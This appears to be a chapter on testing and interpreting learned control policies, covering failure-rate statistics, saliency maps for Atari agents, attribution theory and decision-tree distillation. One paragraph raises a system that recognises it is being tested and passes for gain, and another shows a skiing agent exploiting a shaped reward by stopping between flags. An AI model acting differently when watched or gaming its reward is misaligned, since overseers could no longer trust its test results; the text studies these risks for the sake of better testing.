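Most of these arguments come down to whether a good test record is enough. Let P(s) be how often a situation s comes up, e(s) the probability that the policy makes a mistake in it, and c(s) the cost of that mistake. The expected harm from using the policy is then

Σ P(s) · e(s) · c(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. Testers try to estimate this sum from a sample of situations, and each of its parts gives them a way to go wrong.

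Tests may sample situations from the wrong distribution, P(s). ALVINN's test drives included grass but no bridges, and CoinRun's original levels always had the coin at the end. Testers can vary the conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and LeCun could fairly call that better testing. But a road scene can vary in more ways than anyone can try, so testers have to decide which variations matter. Pomerleau used pictures of the weights to identify the upper corners of the image as important, and then altered those corners. He still needed the tests, but understanding the network made them far more efficient.

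Rare but serious mistakes are hard to rule out by testing, even if the test situations are perfectly representative. If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n, because a policy with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million situations of some kind, engineers therefore need about three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour, one car would have to drive for over 340 years, or a thousand cars for about four months. Retraining the network produces a new policy, so strictly speaking engineers would have to repeat the trials.

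Drug companies have this problem too. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial with a few thousand people, so doctors keep watching for side effects after the drug goes on sale. The same approach suits a machine-learning system if its failures are visible, people can stop using it before many occur, and no single failure would be catastrophic.

Clune worried that someone could use patterns like his to send a self-driving car into a billboard that the car mistakes for a road. The average error rate on ordinary images is almost no guide to this risk, because an attacker can make rare situations common by picking the worst image. His team's discovery partly supports testing, since they searched for inputs that produced wrong answers and did not need a full account of how the network worked. However, they used techniques that can maximise the response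 of any unit inside the network, so they did not test it only from the outside.

LeCun's comparison fits worst when a policy behaves differently under testing, because e(s) in the test then differs from e(s) in use. Aspirin acts the same way whether or not a researcher is keeping records, but a policy acts on its observations, and its actions can depend on any feature of them that marks a situation as a test. If engineers train and test a car on a track with orange cones at every corner, the network might learn to slow down at cones instead of at corners. The car would then do well in every test on that track, without any deception. The problem would be worse with a system that could also work out that it was being tested and had something to gain by passing, because engineers would have to remove every clue, not just the cones.

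More tests of the same kind cannot reveal this fault. Engineers can make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or watch the system closely in use. They can also look for activations in the network that differ between tests and real use, then change them to see whether the policy's actions depend on them. Caruana's argument is strongest here, but he made it with a model that had one curve per input, and nobody can read a large network that way. The methods used to examine the network also need testing, because the evidence will be only as good as the methods that produce it.

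### Where the speakers went afterwards

There is no sign that the debate changed the mind of any of the three listed speakers. In August 2019, Caruana was still arguing in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* (2020) that every data set has flaws and that people often fail to anticipate or detect them. In 2024, he joined Rudin on a panel about interpretable AI (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2024). LeCun returned to the dispute over theory in a discussion with Lipton and others, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* announced with the question of whether deep learning is alchemy or science. In his earlier reply to Rahimi, LeCun had called understanding a good thing and urged Rahimi to work on the theory himself.

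## Game agents explained with saliency maps

Doctors could read the additive pneumonia model because it had one curve for each named input. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, and a curve for a single pixel would be uninformative. Researchers often use saliency maps instead, which mark the parts of the input that the output supposedly depends on, usually as a coloured glow over the game screen. Such a map resembles a record of where a human player is looking, so it is easy to read too much into it.

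### Two ways to make a map

The quicker way uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that such maps were generally poor for agents that play Atari 2600 games, a standard testbed for reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because a gradient can describe a change with no physical meaning. For example, it can describe the brightening of scattered, unrelated pixels, which no event in Pong would cause.

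They therefore blurred the screen one patch at a time and recorded how the agent's output changed. The blurred frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M,

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that equals 1 at the chosen spot and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. In Pong, a blur centred on the ball smears it out, so the network has less information about where the ball is. The saliency of the spot is

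S = ½ Σ (u_a − u′_a)²,

where the sum runs over the actions, u_a is the score the network gives action a on the original frame, and u′_a is its score on the blurred one. The agents saw the game as 80 by 80 grey pixels. Greydanus and colleagues calculated S at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurred versions of each frame.

S measures how much the scores changed but not which action gained. It can be large even when the policy has not changed. If blurring a patch raises the scores of two actions from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, then S is 1, but the probabilities of the actions, which depend only on the difference between the scores, stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities because the maps were sharper.

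Hiding one patch at a time can also miss something the agent uses. Suppose a driving network brakes if it detects either a white line or a kerb. When both are in view, blurring either one changes nothing because the network still detects the other, so the map would be dark in both places.

### Strategies read off the maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders until the agents scored well above human players. Each network had an actor and a critic, like those of the CoinRun agents, and the researchers made a separate saliency map for each.

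The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency maps suggested a different strategy, because they highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the ball as the ball approached. The researchers concluded that the agent was using a precise series of actions to exploit the game's predictability, and that it would not be robust against other opponents.

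That may be true, but the map is weak evidence for it. The researchers blurred only the current frame, and the network had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, in which the ball was still sharp. An agent that tracked the ball closely might have coped with one blurred frame. In a separate test, which they call preliminary, weakening the memory by 1 per cent affected the Pong agent's actions most just before the ball reached the paddle. Deflecting the ball unexpectedly would have tested more directly whether the agent was following it.

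In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top row. In an example from Greydanus and colleagues, the critic's saliency map was fairly dark at first. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall lit up, and it stayed lit for another 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the map shows the critic's response to the tunnel, not the actor's, and in CoinRun the critic's estimates were a poor guide to what the actor did.

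The maps were perhaps most useful for agents that played badly. Several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to respond to the corridors they had emptied of dots rather than to the ghosts chasing them. This led the researchers to check the rewards, which they could do without relying on the maps. They found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, so it carried no direct penalty.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

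In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took a bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence, and none of these was among the eight from Greydanus and colleagues.

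Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent playing a submarine game noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Another paper described a racing agent that "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target.

The three tested claims show that checking can be easy. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised its routes, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent passed the pellet without collecting it. A Space Invaders agent that always shot from the left kept doing so when the researchers turned the enemy formation around, and it failed to clear the ships. Researchers also suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. When they let it play several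 games, it mostly died of suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in a fixed form so that they can be tested. Each claim should state that a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In this form, the popular account of Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

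The next step is to change the state of the game and have the game draw the new screen. Moving the wall of bricks this way, unlike blurring a patch, produces a screen that could occur in the game. The change must also preserve the concept being tested. A mirror image of the wall still contains a tunnel, so if the agent has learned about tunnels in general, the saliency map should have a bright spot at the tunnel's new position. Atrey and colleagues contrast such changes with "fat-hand" interventions, a term from research on causation for changes that accidentally alter other relevant things, as teleporting the player might.

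They made these changes in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which experimenters can set every object's position. They trained new agents without memory and made three kinds of map for each test, based on gradients, blurring and objects. The object maps show how the output changes when a recognised object is painted over with the background colour.

### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel consistently, and it was not symmetrical when they reflected the whole scene. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels wherever they appear.

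This experiment counts against the general claim but does not rule out a narrower one. An agent that always dug its tunnel in the same place during training could have learned to aim at that place, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right. Atrey and colleagues measured changes in the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. A direct test of aiming would count how often the agent sends the ball towards the tunnel at each tunnel position. Their agents were also not the ones Greydanus and colleagues had trained, so the result casts doubt on the earlier conclusion but does not refute it.

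The other two experiments used Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might be using the score as a guide to where it was on its usual route. They changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
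- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They ran 50 games of each kind for up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so two games could have almost the same saliency map and very different outcomes. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The main text and the appendix differ on which of these correlations are statistically significant, but even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

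Atrey and colleagues treat this as a failure of the maps, but the maps correctly highlighted the score. A sensible player would ignore the score, yet changing it harmed the agent's play. The maps did not show how the agent was using the score, which is Rudin's complaint about such maps in general.

Enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps as they approached the player, so the last experiment tested whether the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of play, then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. For object maps, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency were weak in ordinary play and differed in sign from one enemy to another. After the researchers moved the enemies, these correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

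The researchers report no correlation for the other kinds of map either, but their appendix shows one for blurring. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was distinguishable from chance. The casual observation was therefore partly right about ordinary play, but distance probably did not cause the salience. Something else may have changed along with distance, such as where on the board the encounters happened.

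Their recommendation is to use saliency maps as an exploratory tool, for generating hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

### Dividing the credit for one output

The Atari experiments do not show whether a better saliency map would have avoided these problems. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because there may be no single correct way to divide the credit for a non-linear model's output among its inputs.

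The braking network, which computes f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, shows this. Its output is 4 at (5, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), which we take as the baseline. Suppose we want to divide the 4 between x1 and x2. One method multiplies each input by its gradient. Near (5, 1) the function is x1 − x2, so the gradients are 1 and −1, and the credits are 5 and −1.

Another method, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders. If x1 is switched first, the output rises from 0 to 5, and switching x2 then lowers it to 4, so the contributions are 5 for x1 and −1 for x2. If x2 is switched first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and switching x1 then raises it to 4, so the contributions are 3 for x1 and 1 for x2. The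 averages are 4 for x1 and 0 for x2.

Both pairs add up to 4, and the arithmetic in both is correct. They differ because the effect of x2 depends on the value of x1. In a linear model, the order would make no difference.

The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. A car at (0, 0) would be in a lane of no width, so an engineer might prefer to compare with (3, 3), the middle of the same six-metre lane. Both values are then 2.

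| Method | Baseline | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | 5 | −1 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | (3, 3) | 2 | 2 |

So the effect of x2 may come out as negative, zero or positive, depending on choices the engineer makes before looking at the network. Raising x2 by one metre reduces the output from 4 to 3, but the zero is especially easy to misread as meaning that x2 doesn't matter.

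### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that misreadings like this are a general risk with attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

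A model with one input illustrates the source of the difficulty. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline input of 0 and 5 at the actual input of 10. Completeness then requires the credit to be 5. One model's output might rise steadily by half a unit for each unit of input. Another's might rise to 7 at an input of 8, then fall by one for each further unit, reaching 5 at 10. The credit is 5 for both models, but a slightly larger input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

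Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such pairs for any input and any two kinds of local behaviour, under certain conditions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as an all-black image normally does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet.

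Now suppose that someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest probability over all those with the second. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

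This worst-case result shows that a SHAP attribution alone cannot rule out a misleading answer, not that SHAP misleads for any particular trained network. Training might favour well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one input at a time and compared the actual effect with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and similar local methods, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on images.

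The image result needs careful interpretation because each input in that experiment was a single pixel, while people who look at a saliency map usually care about a whole object, such as the ball. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some reason to assign credit to groups of inputs instead. It proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and that group attributions can succeed.

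Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly by running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues is closer to this approach than to SHAP, because its values do not have to add up to a set total and each one measures how the scores change when a particular patch is blurred. People make mistakes when they use these values to answer a different question.

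### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and made new maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise them, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

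Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values at each rectifier in the backward pass, barely changed when the weights were randomised. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help find faults in the trained one. Adebayo and colleagues note that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. People find such maps convincing because they expect a good classifier to respond to an object's edges.

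Randomising the top layers soon destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map, but the outline of the bird in one test image was still visible. Methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the input, so the input remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

Later work has found limits to the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the images. When the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. If an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both show its outline, so their similarity is weaker evidence about the method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised tests that randomise a network from the output layer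 downwards.

Researchers still use the test, but only as a minimum requirement. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it only as a complementary check because of these criticisms. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes a new kind of map that can also resemble an edge detector's output. On 100 images, the maps of a trained network and a fully randomised one had an average correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. This result indicates that the maps don't merely trace edges, but it doesn't establish that they mark the right places. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

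### A planted cue and 31 students

Researchers can show that a saliency map marks the right places only if they already know which cue the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues created such a cue by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame. The brightness of these pixels indicated the move a strong agent would make. The researchers then trained new agents to copy the strong agent's moves. Control agents trained on frames where the pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps distinguished them in all three games by highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them.

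The researchers then tested whether this would help people without expert knowledge. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on the hints and one control, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps added and answered again. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

| More robust agent | Video only | Video with maps |
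|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Agent that used the hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 students also recognized that the hint-using agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not choose the right agent. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement might have come from a second viewing. The researchers also chose a case where the map was correct and the cue was a conspicuous row of dots. They did not ask the students to predict what either agent would do next, or how it would play if the hints disappeared. Including some misleading maps would make the experiment a harder test of whether people can tell when to rely on a map.

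### Maps as measurements

More recent work tries to keep the useful part of saliency maps while meeting the objections of Atrey and Adebayo. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues measure saliency instead of inspecting a few striking frames. Throughout training, they repeatedly add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of screens. Because the screens stay the same, a change in the result must come from the network's weights, not from the size or edges of the objects.

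Beylier and colleagues then compared agents trained under different conditions, checked whether differences in saliency correlated with differences in behaviour, and repeated the main results with other kinds of saliency map. In Breakout, for example, they changed the colours of the bricks to see how well agents trained by different algorithms coped. They also trained agents to control simulated human bodies, giving them both visual input and the positions of the limbs. They report that the method detected agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses, and strategies that the rewards had accidentally encouraged. This is much better evidence than a single map, but a link between saliency and behaviour across agents can still have another cause, so finding one doesn't replace intervening on the particular agent.

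The other obstacle is that researchers seldom know the correct explanation of a real agent's behavior. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console instead, since engineers know exactly how it works. Their software version of the console reproduces the screen and memory of all 64 games they tried, bit for bit, and supplies the gradients that many explanation methods need. A researcher could use a method to identify which byte of a game's program produced a certain pixel, then check the result against the program. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that works on the console could also still fail on a trained network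 that spreads each feature over many units, because the console runs human-written programs whose parts have separate functions.

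## A Pong agent copied into a decision tree

Saliency maps are meant to explain an opaque policy without replacing it. Rudin would replace it with a readable model, but her evidence came mostly from models that make single predictions about people from tabular data. A policy chooses a sequence of actions, often from images, so it is less clear that engineers can follow her advice when building one.

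Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a well-known distillation algorithm, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Their tree for the Atari game Pong won every point in 50 games. They mainly wanted policies that a computer could check, and cared less about whether people could read them.

### How VIPER builds the tree

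A tree for Pong begins with a test such as "is the ball above height 60?". The answer determines the next test, and each path ends in a leaf that names an action: up, down or stay. Reinforcement learning cannot easily train such a tree directly, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action and occasionally changes one abruptly, so there is no gradient to follow. A computer also cannot try every tree, because, as *SPOT* (2025) points out, the number of possible trees grows very rapidly with depth.

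VIPER therefore trains a network first and uses it as a teacher. Each round has four steps:

1. A policy plays ten games. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. The network labels every state that came up with the action it would take there.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and draws a new sample, in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
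4. A standard procedure called CART fits a new tree to the sample. It picks the test that best separates the actions, divides the examples accordingly, and repeats this on each part.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and kept the best tree. Because the network labels the states that the tree itself reaches, the tree also learns what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger already did this, and VIPER adds the weighting. The weight of a state s is

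w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network collects from s by following its own policy, and the minimum is the future reward after the worst available action. Suppose the ball is far away and the three actions are worth 10, 10 and 9.9. The weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the actions are worth 10, 9 and 8, the weight is 2, so the sample contains this state 20 times as often. A small tree then spends its few tests on the moments that decide points.

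Without such weights, the copy that agrees with the network most often may be the wrong choice. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an imaginary corridor, in which the network goes left for 98 steps and then turns into a side passage with a large reward. A copy that always goes left differs from the network only at the turn, but it earns nothing. It does worse than a copy that always goes right, which disagrees with the network almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

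In Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. Even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each, which makes it easy for a computer to check. For five randomly chosen states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the Pong tree's input numbers could shift before its action changed. The answers ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than three seconds to compute. A leading tool for checking networks, run on a network trained for the comparison, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

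This shows that small measurement errors will not change the tree's action at those five states. The researchers could not prove that the tree will win, because that would have required a mathematical model of Atari Pong, which they did not have.

The researchers also used a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses by missing the ball. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played 50 games of the maximum length without a miss. The researchers then tried to prove that it could never miss. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there, the same argument applies from its new position, and the game never ends. The screen is 20 units high and they assumed a vertical speed of at least one unit per step, so they only had to check the next 40 steps. They used a program called Z3 to search all possible starting positions and speeds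 for a case in which the ball didn't return.

Z3 found an exception that had not appeared in 50 perfect games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers fixed this by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in such cases. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Z3 found no exceptions for the repaired tree, which proves that it never loses the toy game under the stated assumptions. The check took less than five seconds.

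Other proofs in the paper are narrower. In cart-pole, a standard task where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, a tree with only three nodes got a perfect score. The proof that it keeps the pole up covers ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In a variant where the cart did not have to travel, the researchers also wanted to prove that the system settles upright. Neither the network nor its tree did this, although both had perfect scores, so the researchers had to build another tree from a different teacher.

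### Named inputs and 769 nodes

The Pong tree's inputs are the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of its own paddle. The network it was copied from took images as input, so a separate step had to convert each image into these quantities for the tree.

Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs already need a model stated in such quantities. But converting the input into these quantities can be the hardest part of the task. A car with a readable braking rule will still hit a pedestrian if its vision system fails to detect the pedestrian. If a network does the converting, part of the policy remains a black box, though people can compare the network's output with what is on the road.

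The names of a tree's variables matter as much as the tree itself. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress the Ms. Pac-Man screen into 16 unnamed numbers, then fits trees to them. One path through a tree leads to action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow this rule, but it doesn't explain the action in terms of ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues also designed a study in which 50 people use such a tree to work out which action it will choose. The study tests whether people can follow the branches, and someone could get every answer right without knowing what F13 measures.

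A tree with 769 nodes is hard to read even with good names. It has 384 tests and 385 leaves. The trees in the comparison with DAgger were at most 16 tests deep, so a patient person could trace any single action, but understanding the whole policy would mean keeping 385 paths in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that one can always extract the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that deep trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

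The tree is large partly because each test compares a single quantity with a fixed number, while a Pong player has to compare two quantities, the heights of the ball and the paddle. The braking rule from the beginning has the same problem. On roads of varying width, a tree that receives x1 and x2 separately has to approximate the condition |x1 − x2| > 2 with a staircase of many small boxes. If it receives the difference x1 − x2 as an input, two tests are enough.

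### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that receive such differences already calculated. Their software reads objects and their properties, such as position and colour, from the game's memory. It then uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns by reinforcement to choose actions based on these named concepts, and VIPER turns that network into a tree.

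When the researchers followed the tree's path for a state in Pong, they found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. Tracking the opponent works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal.

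The cue was good enough during training, as with the van and the grass. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their agent dropped to the level of random play, as did ordinary networks trained on screen images. Saliency maps for the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which had seemed a sensible basis for playing Pong.

An invisible opponent never occurs in training, so an image-based network might fail partly because the screen looks strange. Delfosse and colleagues also cite results from a milder change, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. There is less doubt about the concept-based agent, because its tree explicitly tests the distance between the paddles.

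They corrected the agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects. Agents trained this way could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5 out of a possible 21, compared with 17.2 for agents that still received the opponent's position and 16.4 for the image-based networks. Pomerleau had needed a program to repaint the roadside in his training images, but here removing one named input was enough. Somebody still had to decide that the agent shouldn't rely on the opponent, which is a good cue in the unmodified game.

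Correcting an agent's reward was harder. In a skiing game, agents failed to learn to pass between pairs of flags because the reward for doing so came only at the end. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. They could see from the tree what the agent was responding to, but not which reward would produce the intended behaviour.

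### Where readable policies keep up with networks

On simple control tasks, small trees can match networks. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared trees of at most 16 leaves with networks on 17 tasks. They built some trees with VIPER and others with their own method, which improves a tree directly from rewards without a teacher. A selection of the average scores shows the range:

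| Task | Better tree method | Better network method |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 493.75 | 492.62 |
| Crossing an 8-by-8 frozen lake | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Navigating a 3D grid | 49.30 | 53.20 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Swinging a pole up and balancing it | 444 | 599 |

Each average comes from only three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The navigation task shows a weakness of copying. VIPER's teacher network scored zero there and so did its tree, while the tree trained directly scored 49.30.

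A tree with four leaves was enough to balance the pole, and Vos and Verwer can describe its whole policy in words. If the pole is leaning left and turning left, the policy pushes the cart left, and it pushes right when the pole is leaning right and turning right. If the pole is turning back towards the middle, the policy pushes towards the side the pole is leaning to. For the swing-up task, they drew a tree with 29 nodes. They concede that it may be too large to interpret exactly, but they could still explain its branches for a cart near either end of the track. Near-optimal performance on that task required at least 64 leaves.

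Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled existing networks into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several inputs) and tiny networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly readable policies could solve Pong, whose state the researchers described with 20 numbers, but none could solve the submarine game Seaquest, whose state took 180.

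A readable policy may still be able to play Seaquest, even though the trees in this comparison failed. Those trees were small, and the choice of inputs may matter too. Delfosse and colleagues report an average of 2,411 points in Seaquest for agents that received only selected properties of the objects, such as their positions. That is above the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues count as a solution, although the two experiments differ in several ways. Agents that received every property and every relation between objects averaged only 1,055. Human players average about 20,000.

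Readability is hard to compare across such different policies, so Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. They used the time the program took to choose an action to approximate the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading all of it. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. This is because a tree uses only one path to choose each action, but someone reading the whole program has to read every path.

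No type of policy was best everywhere. The best combination of score and readability came from a tree in Pong and from a tiny network in a moon-landing game. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong, perhaps because their simplicity kept them from fitting accidental details. The readability measures agree with earlier studies of human readers on some points, such as larger trees being harder to read, but they don't account for what the variables mean. Replacing "ball height" with "F13" would leave the running time unchanged and hardly affect the size.

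The concept-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues did at least as well as image-based networks on all nine Atari games they tried. This comparison favors the trees more than it appears to. In some games, the researchers gave the guided agents extra rewards that they had designed. The image-based networks also did unusually badly under the chosen settings. In Kangaroo, they scored 790, compared with 13,297 on an older version of the game with its usual settings.

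Some tree designs recover performance by giving up some interpretability. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, ordinary trees did worst and oblique trees slightly better. A network did best, and a "soft" tree, which blends its branches instead of choosing one, came close. Both had more than 400 parameters and were hardly readable. Qian and colleagues' trees kept nearly all of their teachers' scores in two Atari games, but still relied on a network to turn the screen into the numbers they used.

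Programs are an alternative to trees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that behaved similarly. They report that such programs can drive more smoothly than the networks and adapt more easily to new surroundings. Bastani and colleagues object that this approach does worse than networks even on cart-pole.

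### A good policy or a true explanation

A distilled tree can play well without explaining the network it came from. How much this matters depends on how people use the tree. If the tree replaces the network, its rules describe exactly how the agent chooses actions. This follows Rudin's advice, even though the tree was trained to imitate a black box. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only serves to explain them, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies.

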